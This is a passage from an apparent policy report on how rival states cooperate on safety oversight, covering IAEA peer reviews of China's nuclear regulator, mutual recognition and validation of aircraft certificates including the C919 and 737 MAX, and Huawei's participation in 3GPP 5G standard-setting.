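WHO gave a verdict on each vaccine, and governments could act on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not do this for nuclear power plants, and its peer review missions offer only advice. China has hosted these missions since 2000, and the three most recent teams included Americans. China was free to ignore their advice each time but followed most of it.

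### The standards

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals set out one objective, to protect people and the environment from radiation, and ten principles. The Safety Requirements state what must be in place, such as a regulator with legal authority and enough competent staff. The Safety Guides recommend ways to meet the requirements.

IAEA staff outline each standard, then draft it with consultants. Madsen explains in *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* that five committees of national experts, covering nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies, review the drafts. Member states then comment, and a Commission on Safety Standards endorses the text. According to the IAEA's *International safety standards*, the Director General can approve a guide, but requirements go to the Board of Governors, on which member states' governments sit.

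None of this binds a member state by itself. A country can make a standard binding by writing it into its own law. According to IAEA lecture slides (2025), the standards also bind the IAEA in its own work, and a state that wants the agency's help with a project has to accept them for that project.

China wrote the IAEA's safety standards into its own rules. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010) found Chinese nuclear law "heavily based" on them. In some cases, officials had delayed new rules because they expected the IAEA to revise the matching standard, and the reviewers advised them not to wait.

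### Safety is not safeguards

The IAEA is better known for *safeguards*, its inspections to detect whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. These have little in common with its safety work, though proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often confuse the two.

| | Safety | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent accidents and limit the harm they do | Detect diversion to weapons |
| Main doubt about the state | Whether it is competent | Whether it is honest |
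| Legal basis | Voluntary standards and a convention | A binding agreement with the IAEA |
| Who checks | Mostly regulators from other countries, by invitation | IAEA inspectors, under the agreement |
| Result | Advice | A finding on compliance, which can go to the UN Security Council |

According to the IAEA (2014), safeguards are meant to give confidence that states are keeping their obligations, and the agency assesses a state's nuclear activities as a whole. Safety reviewers, by contrast, don't try to find out whether the host is hiding something. China is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so even its safeguards agreement covers only civil facilities that it has offered for inspection.

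The IAEA also sends advisory missions on *nuclear security*, a separate subject that means protecting material and plants from theft and sabotage. World Nuclear News' *China committed to nuclear security, says IAEA* reports that Joseph Sandoval of Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, led a team that examined physical protection at a Chinese power plant. China let him in as an adviser, at a time and place it had agreed to.

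### How a mission works

The IAEA began reviewing national regulators in 1989. In 2006 it combined several overlapping services into the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which had run 149 missions by the end of 2024. The IAEA's *IRRS home* describes the process:

1. A government asks for a mission, usually two or three years ahead. The IAEA can suggest one but can't insist.
2. The country assesses itself against the standards. It answers questionnaires, attaches evidence and draws up a plan to fix the problems it finds, which usually takes more than nine months.
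3. The IAEA and the host agree on the scope. The host can leave out particular agencies or facilities, though it should give a reason.
4. The IAEA recruits the team, typically 12 to 21 experts, and consults the host to avoid conflicts of interest. The team receives the self-assessment, in English, two months before the visit.
5. For 9 to 15 days the team interviews officials and watches the regulator's staff at work, including at the sites they oversee.
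6. The team makes *recommendations* on matters covered by the Safety Requirements. It makes *suggestions* where a change would help but isn't essential to meet them. It also records good practices for other countries to copy.
7. The host checks the draft for factual errors. The IAEA encourages it to publish the final report but leaves the choice to the host.
8. Two to four years later, the host can invite a follow-up team to check its progress.

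The IAEA (2010) described its visit to China as "not an inspection, nor an audit". An IRRS team works mostly from what the host has written about itself, whereas an FDA inspector in a drug factory looks for deleted test results. The IRRS method depends on the host wanting to know its own weaknesses. A regulator could probably deceive the team, but one that wanted to would have little reason to invite it.

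### Three missions to China

China's regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), is part of the environment ministry. The NNSA hosted a review under the older programme in 2000 and a follow-up in 2004, then three IRRS missions.

| | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Broad review, without transport, medical exposure or security | Follow-up | Full review |
| Leader's country | United Kingdom | Canada | United Kingdom |
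| Reactors operating in China | 10 | 32 | 59 |
| Outcome | 39 recommendations, 40 suggestions | 8 of the 79 still open, 3 new recommendations | Count not announced |

The IAEA warns readers not to use the number of findings to rank countries, since a wider review will naturally produce more of them.

The 2010 team found no problem with the NNSA's independence within government, because it sat in the environment ministry, which was separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. But the team described the regulator as "a name rather than a real body". Its responsibilities were scattered through the ministry, and the vice minister in charge had other work. The team asked the government to make the NNSA an integrated authority within the ministry.

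The 2010 team was more worried about capacity. China planned to have around 100 reactors by 2020, and the NNSA couldn't compete with the industry for experienced engineers. The team wanted the regulator to have more money, staff and freedom in hiring, and to do more of its own checks on the safety analyses that companies submitted.

The law was out of date and spread over many documents. China was drafting a Nuclear Safety Act to bring it together and expected to pass it within three years. The team urged China to hurry and to state clearly in the new law that the operator has the main responsibility for safety.

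### What had changed by 2016

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016) sorts the 2010 findings into three groups:

| | Closed | Closed on progress and confidence | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (39) | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| Suggestions (40) | 32 | 6 | 2 |

The clearest change was in staffing. The NNSA's regional offices had grown from 100 people to 331, its technical centre from 162 to 600, and its nuclear safety departments in Beijing from 59 to 85, bringing their combined staff from 321 to 1,016. The budget for nuclear and radiation safety regulation had quadrupled to 45 million yuan. Pay had also become more competitive, partly because salaries at state-owned nuclear companies had fallen.

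These are large increases, but the number of operating reactors had also tripled, and the regulator had about 32 people per operating reactor in both 2010 and 2016. It therefore needed much of the extra staff to keep up with the new reactors, and slower construction made this easier. China had 56 reactors operating or being built in 2016 and reached about 90 only in 2025, five years later than planned.

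Some of the closures were generous. In 2010 the team had suggested a single national agency for disposing of radioactive waste. China didn't create one, but the follow-up team closed the suggestion because Chinese rules made the operator of each disposal site responsible for its safety, which was all the underlying standard required. The team also closed the recommendation on operators' responsibility because a draft of the Nuclear Safety Act covered it. The latest version of the draft wasn't public, so the reviewers, who had seen only the 2013 version, relied on an assurance that it still contained the principle.

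The follow-up team was stricter about radiation protection for workers, where the 2010 team had found that the health and environment ministries had overlapping duties. Chinese officials described new meetings and a joint notice. But when the team visited an irradiation facility, it learned that a third body, the work safety administration, had taken over some of the health ministry's duties and wasn't coordinating with the NNSA at all. This wasn't in the paperwork, and the team left both findings on the subject open.

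The recommendation to pass the Nuclear Safety Act also stayed open. The law, which makes the operator fully responsible for safety, took effect on 1 January 2018. The 2004 follow-up mission had already noted the plan for such a law, so foreign reviewers had been encouraging it for about 14 years. They may have influenced its content, but they could not decide when it would pass.

### The 2025 mission

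In 2016 the IAEA advised China to host another full review within ten years of the 2010 mission. The review took place in July 2025, fifteen years after that mission, and the pandemic may explain some of the delay. The team had 20 regulators from 17 countries, including the United States and Russia, plus four IAEA staff and a Japanese observer.

The IAEA (2025) said the team had found a "strong, competent and trusted" regulator. It praised the NNSA's use of AI tools to speed up its work. It asked for a documented way of planning inspections, clearer strategies for protecting people in an emergency, and a programme to oversee safety culture. It also asked China to keep its rules in line with the latest IAEA standards.

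Staffing was again a concern, and the Chinese side discussed the shortage with the team. With 59 reactors in operation, the NNSA would need nearly 1,900 people to match its 2016 ratio of staff to reactors. Only the government can fund a solution, even if peer reviewers point out the shortage every few years.

### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Convention

Much of this system exists because of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which spread radioactive material across Europe. Within months, governments agreed on two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022) calls it the first binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations. The convention covers only civil power plants on land.

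In 1989, before the Cold War had ended, nuclear plant operators from both blocs met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members, which include Chinese operators, send experienced staff to review one another's plants and share reports of faults. WANO keeps its reviews confidential to let managers admit mistakes without worrying about newspapers or their own regulator, so outsiders can't check how good the reviews are.

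Operators in hostile countries had a selfish reason to cooperate. A badly run plant in a rival state threatened their own business, because an accident anywhere can turn voters and governments against nuclear power everywhere. This shared risk is unusual among the products in these cases. A bad batch of one company's drug, for example, may even help its competitors.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, governments improved emergency communication and expanded the peer reviews, but gave the existing arrangements little more force. Even after two major accidents, they were unwilling to give foreigners power over their reactors. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention to set stricter design requirements, but the parties couldn't agree and in 2015 adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration instead.

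The Convention does oblige its parties to report on their own safety and to take part in review meetings, held every three years. Each party submits a national report, and the others send written questions. The parties then meet in groups that mix countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none at all. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) shows how this worked at the latest meeting, in April 2026:

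- Of the 98 parties, 87 attended. Thirteen had submitted no national report, and 11 others, including China, had submitted theirs late.
- The parties had sent 5,481 written questions, and only 79 received no answer. Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear plant, was one of three parties that didn't respond to their questions.
- Twelve parties had published their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The IAEA was to publish the others 90 days afterwards, except where a party objected.

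Each group has to agree by consensus on its report on each country. The country under review belongs to the group, so it can presumably resist criticism it dislikes. The groups listed 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, but also 207 areas of good performance and 22 good practices.

The meeting also showed how far technical review can continue between countries at war. Ukraine reported that it couldn't fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia has occupied since 2022. Both countries attended, and Russia gave one of the three talks in a session on strengthening regulators. The parties recorded their disagreements about the plant and continued the review, which had no power to return the plant to Ukrainian control.

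### Buying reactors from rivals

China also had reason to follow foreign practice because it bought foreign reactors. Starting in the 1980s, it imported French designs, and later Russian ones and the American AP1000. Regulators in the supplier countries knew these designs or similar ones. In the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, which American and French regulators started in 2006, authorities licensing the same design compared their reviews. China's regulator took part but still issued its own licences, so this was reliance rather than mutual recognition.

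Both sides soon benefited. In 2018 China became the first country to operate an AP1000 and the first to operate an EPR, a newer French design. Western regulators with the same models under construction or review then had a reason to learn from China's operating experience. By 2016 China was also exporting reactors, and it asked the IAEA team to discuss how it should cooperate with the countries that bought them.

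A country that buys a reactor still needs to check the seller. In 2010, the IAEA team told the NNSA to do more auditing of foreign factories that made equipment for Chinese plants.

Commercial ties have since weakened. In 2019 the United States put China General Nuclear, one of the country's main reactor operators, on the Entity List and accused it of seeking American technology for military use. An American regulator still joined the 2025 mission. Peer review continued despite the dispute, probably because reviewers study how a regulator works and need very little of the technology that export controls protect.

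### Do the missions change anything?

China closed most of the findings from the 2010 mission, but it might have made many of the same changes anyway. The Fukushima accident happened eight months after the mission. According to the follow-up report, China strengthened its regulator after the mission "and especially after the Fukushima Accident". The rapid growth in the number of reactors would also have required more staff whatever the reviewers said.

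In 2010 the environment ministry already wanted to turn the NNSA into a more integrated body but hadn't yet taken the idea to the State Council. The foreign team then recommended the change to the government, along with more staff and better pay. Such a report could have helped the agency ask its own government for money, and inviting critics makes more sense if they are likely to support the host's requests.

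This would also explain why some recommendations remained open in 2016. The NNSA couldn't pass a law, make other ministries coordinate with it, or write the national strategy for radioactive waste that the team had requested. Those three recommendations depended on other parts of the state, which foreign experts had no power to compel.

An IAEA team reviewed plans to run China's first home-built power reactor, at Qinshan, for 50 years instead of the 30 it was designed for. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the team, which included an American, found significant progress in managing the reactor's ageing and recommended further improvements.

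All of these assessments come from the IAEA or from experts it recruited. Five of the 11 foreign regulators on the 2016 team had also been on the 2010 team. These five knew the system well and could spot changes, but they were partly judging whether their own advice had worked. The assessments measured laws, staff and procedures, which are easier to observe than a lower risk of an accident.

The IAEA has no penalty for a country that ignores a recommendation, and a government that expects an embarrassing review can choose not to request one. ICAO's audits of aviation authorities are harder to avoid. Publication puts some pressure on governments, but only on those that agree to publication. China allowed the IAEA to publish the 2010 and 2016 reports, including the findings that China had failed to resolve, and said in 2025 that it planned to publish the next one.

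The safety standards cover only peaceful uses, so IRRS teams do not review military facilities such as submarine reactors or weapons plants, although an accident there could also spread radiation across a border. This exclusion makes the missions possible, since China would be unlikely to invite an American regulator if the visit might include its weapons programme. The exclusion works because governments can usually separate civil power stations from military sites, with different buildings, staff and rules for each.

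## Recognising another state's certificate: aircraft airworthiness

No country could examine every foreign aircraft before it lands, so the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, generally requires states to accept each other's airworthiness certificates. If a Chinese airliner arrives in Paris with a valid certificate from China's regulator, France normally has to accept that the aircraft is fit to fly. This duty is binding, unlike the advice from a peer review mission. But if a French airline wanted to buy the same model, European regulators would first examine the design. They have spent years doing that for the C919, China's competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737.

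### The treaty and its minimum standards

Every aircraft that flies internationally must carry a *certificate of airworthiness* from the country that registered it. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, other members must recognise the certificate if the rules behind it are at least as strict as the minimum standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation body. ICAO adopted those standards in 1949 as Annex 8 to the Convention. Annex 8 lists what a country's rules must cover, such as structural strength, handling and engines, but leaves the detailed design code to each country.

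A country that doesn't meet a standard must notify ICAO under Article 38. When ICAO amends a standard, a member that won't change its own rules to match has 60 days to report this. Departing from a standard is legal but can be inconvenient, because an aircraft that fell short of an airworthiness standard when its country certified it needs permission from each country it enters. Its certificate must also list the shortfall.

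Article 33 works only if countries apply the rules they claim to have, so ICAO has run mandatory audits of its members since 1999. Auditors ask several hundred questions about a country's laws, aviation authority, licensing, airline operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air traffic services and airports. The score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO publishes the scores and warns other members if it finds a serious, immediate risk. A score measures how well a government can oversee aviation, not whether a particular aircraft is safe.

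The Soviet Union pulled out of the 1944 conference and joined ICAO only in November 1970. Until then, other countries had no treaty duty to recognise its certificates, and flights depended on separate deals, such as the one that let Aeroflot and Pan Am open a route between Moscow and New York in 1968. Once it joined, the Soviet Union and other members had to recognise each other's certificates if they met the minimum standards, and the Soviet Union had to report where its own rules differed. Membership didn't get Soviet designs approved for Western airlines, because Article 33 doesn't cover designs.

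### One aircraft and its design

A certificate of airworthiness confirms that an individual aircraft matches an approved design and is in a safe condition. A *type certificate* approves the design itself, and the manufacturer gets it from its own country's regulator. Luo Ronghuai, who ran the programme for China's ARJ21 regional jet, explained the difference in the World Economic Forum's *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet* (2015). The ARJ21 had just received its Chinese type certificate, but the first aircraft still needed its own certificate before an airline could receive it.

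The difference matters most when an aircraft is sold abroad. The buyer's country registers the aircraft and becomes responsible for its certificate of airworthiness, so it usually wants to approve the design first. Some countries in South-East Asia and Africa simply accept a Chinese type certificate, according to Luo, but the United States and the European Union don't. A Chinese-registered aircraft can still fly to countries that haven't approved its design. The C919 made its first international flight in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Can China's C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026), while the European review was still under way.

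Annex 8 also requires the country that approved the design to keep monitoring the safety of the whole fleet, decide when a fault needs a mandatory repair, and tell every country that has registered the aircraft.

### How validation works

*Validation* is the process by which one aviation authority examines another's design approval before issuing its own. The United States and China signed an agreement on this in October 2005, but the detailed procedures under it came only in 2017. They are in the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) signed with the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). For a new aircraft, the procedures work like this:

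1. The manufacturer applies through its own regulator, which sends the file to the second authority. The file describes the design and explains how it meets each requirement.
2. The two authorities agree on how much review the design needs. The first aircraft in a product category normally gets a full technical validation, and later ones get a more limited review.
3. The second authority studies the design and writes a work plan, which lists the features it will examine and how closely. In a limited review it can look only at 15 kinds of issue, called safety elements, such as a new use of a known technology or an exemption from a rule. It must justify any finding that it wants to check for itself.
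4. The first authority does most of the checking, including checks against the second country's rules, and certifies that the design complies.
5. The second authority issues its own type certificate.

Each side accepts the other's approval of minor design changes and many spare parts without an application. If a larger change needs a new certificate but involves none of the safety elements, the second authority issues one without technical review, within 35 working days of confirming that the application is complete and the fees are paid.

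A full validation is therefore a form of reliance, while acceptance of a minor change is close to mutual recognition.

The two countries already had very similar rules. China modelled its aviation regulator on the FAA, according to Kraus's *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (2010), and the Chinese regulations even use the same part numbers as the American ones. But the FAA was still not confident in how China applied its rules, and about a month after the two authorities announced the procedures, it listed subjects on which it wanted more evidence of China's ability. For large aircraft, the FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) includes every rule on performance and handling in flight, every rule on wiring, and all but seven of the rules on engine installation. It includes a much smaller share of the rules on structural strength, 11 sections in all.

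China can get a subject taken off the list by showing that American reviewers seldom find gaps in its work. The FAA can add to the list only if it has evidence that the gaps are increasing. The two sides can thus build trust one subject at a time, and China can benefit before it has won the FAA's full confidence.

The EU's agreement with China took effect on 1 September 2020, more than a year after the two sides signed it. The text, in the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018), follows the same model:

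| | United States and China | European Union and China |
|---|---|---|
| First aircraft of a given kind | Full technical validation | Special scrutiny, including of the other authority's methods |
| Later aircraft | Review limited to the safety elements | Depends on the other authority's record and past validations |
| Deadline for a technical review | None | None in the agreement |
| Ways out | 60 days' notice | Six months' notice, or suspension after talks and 30 days' notice |

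The European agreement also tries to prevent discrimination. An authority that sets special conditions for a foreign design may not demand more than it would of a similar domestic product. Each side must help the other gain "unimpeded access" to the companies it regulates, and each accepts the other's oversight of factories. The FDA has no comparable arrangement for Chinese drug factories, and its inspectors have had trouble getting visas to visit them. Under the European agreement, either side can still act at once if it sees a reasonable risk to safety, but it must explain itself in writing within 15 working days.

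### The ARJ21

In March 1995 the FAA certified a Chinese design, the Y-12 IV, a small propeller aircraft that its manufacturer had modified to meet American requirements. The ARJ21, a jet with up to 90 seats, was a much harder project. Neither Comac, its state-owned manufacturer, nor Chinese regulators had experience of certifying a jet. The US government helped pay for advice on overseeing the aircraft's development.

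In 2010 the FAA began a *shadow certification*, in which its staff watched the Chinese regulator assess the ARJ21. The FAA uses such exercises to find out whether it can rely on another authority (FAA, 2018). In a full technical validation, by contrast, the FAA is directly involved and intends to issue an approval.

American staff followed a selection of tests from the written plan through to the result, including the hardest possible braking, the lowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the ground, and flight in natural icing. The icing test held up the project because Comac spent four years looking for suitable weather in north-west China, completed only part of the test, and finally took the aircraft to North America. Luo said that his company had 50 to 60 people working on certification in Shanghai and the regulator had another 30 to 40, while Boeing had more than 250 for flight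 tests in Seattle.

China issued the ARJ21's type certificate on 30 December 2014, and the shadow process ended early the next year without American approval following. In October 2015, Govindasamy and Miller of Reuters reported that the two regulators had fallen out over technical and bureaucratic issues. People close to Comac thought the FAA was stalling, partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through the shadow process, and that Comac planned a later version to meet American standards.

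The FAA's account fits its general description of shadow certification. But before the process began, a Comac official told FlightGlobal that Comac could apply for an American certificate if China's regulator passed. Both accounts may be accurate, since a pass would only have allowed Comac to apply. The FAA never formally refused the aircraft, so it never had to publish technical reasons that outsiders could compare with the political explanation.

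The exercise may still have helped the two regulators. In its 2017 list, the FAA went through the rules for large aircraft section by section, but for helicopters and engines it wrote only that it would decide after the first full validation. The FAA had probably learned from watching the ARJ21 tests which Chinese findings it could trust.

### The C919

China certified the larger C919 in September 2022, and it entered service the following year. By July 2026, Comac had delivered 37 to Chinese airlines. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had begun working with the company about a year before China issued its certificate, so the two reviews overlapped.

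Comac originally hoped for European approval in 2025. In April of that year, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, ruled this out and said that certification would take another three to six years, putting it between 2028 and 2031. AviTrader (2025) reported that EASA still had to validate the design and components and do its flight tests. EASA has not since announced a firm date.

The process has four stages, according to Aviation A2Z (2026): a design review, ground tests, flight tests, and a final check that the aircraft complies and the manufacturer has resolved every finding. Two EASA pilots flew the C919 in Shanghai in November 2025, and the flight tests continued into the following summer. They included deliberate stalls, in which the wings lose lift. *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the flights were nearly finished.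 Two unnamed sources gave the favourable verdict in the title, but they also warned that approval was not imminent.

The final stage could still take a long time. The European agreement protects proprietary data, so outsiders may never see a full list of the open findings or learn how serious they are. One outstanding question is how durable the aircraft is. The oldest C919s were having their first deep maintenance checks in June, and Chen (2026), in *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*, reported that the results should help foreign inspectors judge this. Comac couldn't have supplied this evidence in 2022, because no airline had yet flown the aircraft.

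It's hard to say whether EASA is being unusually slow. AvioRadar says that Western aircraft typically receive their original certificates one to two years after their first flight. That is a poor benchmark for the C919, because EASA has to assess both a new aircraft and, under the agreement, the methods of a regulator whose large jets it has little experience of. The agreement therefore makes a slow first review likely. Comac will have a better case for complaint if the next Chinese airliner takes as long.

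Airlines outside Europe effectively rely on EASA's approval too, although they have no say in how it certifies aircraft. An executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent group said that the C919 would have better prospects with a Western certificate (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*).

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX strongly justifies China's caution about American approvals. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and other authorities, including China's, approved it while relying largely on the FAA's work. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

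In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA officials responsible for the approval did not fully understand the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Delegation is normal in aviation, and under the 2017 procedures each side is to treat findings by the other authority's delegates as that authority's own. A Chinese regulator who relies on the FAA may therefore be relying on Boeing's staff.

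China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. It had nearly 100 of them, more than any other country, and pointed out that both accidents involved new aircraft that crashed soon after take-off. The FAA said the next day that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents.

| Authority | Grounded the 737 MAX | Cleared it to return |
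|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

Regulators let the aircraft fly again in the reverse of the order in which they had grounded it. Normally the authority that certified an aircraft takes the lead when something goes wrong, and others follow. This time China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, then did their own reviews before letting it fly again. China also joined the international panel that examined how the FAA had certified the flight controls.

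There is little reason to suspect that China grounded the aircraft because of its trade war with the United States, as some people did, since regulators around the world also grounded it within days and investigations later proved them right. A political motive is more plausible for the slow return to service. China's regulator concluded in December 2021 that Boeing's changes were adequate, a year after the FAA had, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. The pandemic had sharply reduced air travel in China, which may explain much of the delay after that decision, though it's difficult to rule out a political motive.

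### Engines and deliveries in 2025

Politics was much more visible in the trade dispute of 2025. In April, as the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, Chinese airlines stopped taking new Boeing aircraft, reportedly on Beijing's orders. Boeing flew some finished jets back to the United States. Deliveries resumed in June, after the two governments agreed on a truce.

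In late May, the United States suspended some licences to export aviation technology to Comac, including the engines for the C919. CFM, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, makes those engines. The United States lifted the suspension in early July.

Neither government appears to have altered a technical finding. China didn't withdraw its approval of the 737 MAX, and its airlines kept flying the ones they had. The United States didn't declare the C919's engine unsafe. EASA's estimate of three to six years can't have been a reaction to the engine suspension, because Guillermet gave it a month earlier. Each government could put pressure on the other through orders and export licences, which it controls directly and can restore within weeks. Changing a safety finding would have been a worse way to apply pressure, since other countries' regulators could check the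 same evidence and a false finding would damage the regulator's reputation.

A deliberate delay would be harder to detect. Neither agreement sets a deadline for a technical review, so a regulator under political pressure could keep asking reasonable questions for years. The US–China procedures do require both authorities to track how long approvals take. If reviews of Chinese aircraft consistently took longer than reviews of similar aircraft from elsewhere, that would be some evidence of bias. But there have been too few Chinese applications to make the comparison.

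Even a European certificate would not protect Comac from another suspension of engine supplies. Chinese companies are developing a replacement engine, but a C919 with it would need further approval from Chinese and European regulators.

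## Writing standards with a sanctioned rival: Huawei in 3GPP

Competing manufacturers write the technical specifications for mobile networks together before any of them can sell the equipment, whereas an aviation authority examines a design after one manufacturer has finished it. Huawei has been one of the largest contributors to these specifications, and it kept participating after the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. American engineers then had to work out what they could legally tell Huawei in meetings.

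### How 3GPP writes a specification

3GPP is a joint project of seven standards organisations and is not itself a legal entity. The seven are ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, TTA in South Korea, TSDSI in India, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. The 3GPP working procedures (2025) let any company that belongs to one of these organisations take part in its own right rather than as part of a national delegation. A company loses its place only if it resigns, ceases to exist or is expelled by the organisation it joined through, so an American sanction doesn't automatically remove Huawei.

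Three specification groups cover the radio network, the core network and phones, and the system as a whole. Their working groups do most of the drafting:

1. At least four members propose a piece of work and name a rapporteur to coordinate it.
2. Companies submit written proposals, called contributions, and the working group looks for a consensus.
3. The specification group approves the result, usually at a quarterly plenary meeting. After that, anyone who wants to alter the text must submit a change request.
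4. The seven partners turn the specification into national or regional standards. 3GPP urges them not to change the technical content.

3GPP publishes its work in numbered releases. According to its introduction for newcomers, manufacturers can start building to a release once 3GPP freezes it, and by then other engineers are already working on later ones.

Consensus in 3GPP means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, so it doesn't require unanimity. If a small minority still objects, the chair can declare a *working agreement* and let the work continue on the majority's terms. An opponent can challenge this and force a vote, but 3GPP's rules treat voting as a last resort, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass.

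Each member has one vote, and a large corporate group may include many members, so 3GPP limits each group to 16 votes. A group that casts all 16 can block a proposal alone only if the total is 55 votes or fewer. At 55, the other 39 votes make up 70.9%, just short of the share needed to pass. In the coordination group that oversees the project, each of the seven partner organisations has one vote and five votes are enough to pass a decision, so neither the Chinese partner nor the American one can block it alone.

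### Why phone standards hold together

A phone has to work with base stations that other companies made, often in other countries. If China and the West adopted different standards, Huawei would find it harder to sell abroad, and American chip designers would need separate products for China. Something similar happened with 3G, when a phone built for one standard often couldn't use a network built for another.

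A company can also test interoperability without trusting its competitors, by connecting its own phone to a rival's base station and checking whether the call goes through.

Security requirements are harder to share. A network with a hidden weakness still carries calls, so the operator and its customers may not notice it. A government might benefit if a rival country's networks were easy to tap, but it gains very little from phones that don't connect.

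3GPP avoids some political disputes by accommodating different national regulations. If a country's regulations require a particular option, the technical groups must include it in the specifications and are not supposed to debate whether it belongs there.

### The choice of channel codes for 5G

Radio noise corrupts some of the bits a phone sends or receives. A *channel code* adds extra bits, calculated from the message, so that the receiver can correct the errors. 4G used turbo codes for data. Engineers wanted faster decoding for 5G, and in 2016 they mainly debated two alternatives.

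Robert Gallager invented *low-density parity-check* (LDPC) codes at MIT in the early 1960s. The transmitter adds bits so that certain small sets of bits each contain an even number of 1s. If a set arrives as 1, 0, unknown, 1, the unknown bit must be 0. Each bit belongs to several sets, so recovering a bit in one set helps to recover missing bits in others. The receiver can work on many sets at once, which makes LDPC codes fast on long blocks of data.

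*Polar codes* are newer. Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer, published them in 2009. They combine equally unreliable transmissions so that some positions in the message become more reliable and others less. Take a channel that loses half of its bits:

1. To send two bits, *a* and *b*, the transmitter sends *a* + *b* (which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1) and then *b*.
2. The receiver works out *a* first and needs both transmitted bits to do so. It fails with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.
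3. Once it knows *a*, either transmitted bit is enough to recover *b*. It then fails with probability 0.5² = 25%.
4. Applying the same step again gives four positions, with failure rates of 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%.

After many repetitions, almost every position is either nearly perfect or nearly useless. The transmitter puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with fixed values that the receiver already knows. The standard decoder works through the positions in order, so longer blocks tend to take more time to decode.

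Huawei was the main supporter of polar codes. On 8 October 2016, it announced a "breakthrough" with them in a field trial (Huawei, 2016). Two days later the radio working group met in Lisbon, where it planned to choose the code for ordinary mobile broadband data. Samsung, Qualcomm and Nokia supported LDPC codes.

Another group, which included Ericsson, Orange, LG and Sony, had doubts about both polar and LDPC codes. Its proposal, AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), pointed out that nobody had built polar codes into a commercial product, and questioned how much chip area and energy a fast decoder would need. It also recorded concerns about LDPC codes that could handle many block sizes. AccelerComm's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) reports that the working group had asked companies for more details at its previous meeting, especially on LDPC.

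Some of the evidence came from companies with a stake in the result. *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, by the Chinese blogger 阿米尔C, reproduces a comparison that cites Huawei for the claim that polar codes could be decoded within 16 microseconds at every block length, and Qualcomm for the same claim about LDPC. This was less of a problem than it would be in a drug trial, because the mathematics was public and any competitor could run its own simulations.

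At the Lisbon meeting, the group chose LDPC for blocks of more than 1,024 bits and postponed the decision on shorter blocks until November, when it met in Reno, Nevada. There, according to a participant's comment on 3G4G's *5G New Radio NR architecture options* (2016), it chose LDPC for all of the data and polar codes for the control channel, which carries short messages such as instructions about when a phone may transmit.

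The split made good technical sense, since LDPC works well on long blocks and polar codes on short ones. Supporters of polar codes had reported simulations in which these codes outperformed the older code used for 4G control messages by 1.5 decibels at equal complexity. But the split also gave each camp a part of the standard and a chance to earn patent royalties from it. The result alone doesn't show how much that influenced the decision.

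Many Chinese companies, including ZTE, OPPO and Xiaomi, backed Huawei's proposal in Reno. Lenovo, also Chinese, had supported LDPC for data in Lisbon. When the story resurfaced in China in 2018, critics online called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its founder publicly defended it. 3GPP's rules left Lenovo free to follow its commercial interests, but many people in China expected it to support Huawei as the national champion.

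### How much of 5G is Huawei's?

The usual measures are patents, contributions and leadership posts, and all of them are flawed.

In early 2021 the patent data company IPlytics put Huawei's share of declared 5G patent families at about 15%, the largest of any company. Qualcomm had about 11% and ZTE about 10%. (A family is a group of patents on the same invention in different countries.) 3GPP tells members to declare patents they believe are essential "or potentially essential" to its work, and it doesn't check the declarations. Companies have a reason to declare too many, since they risk little by doing so and may have trouble enforcing an important patent they leave out. Specialists who examined samples of declared mobile patents have generally found that fewer than half were essential.

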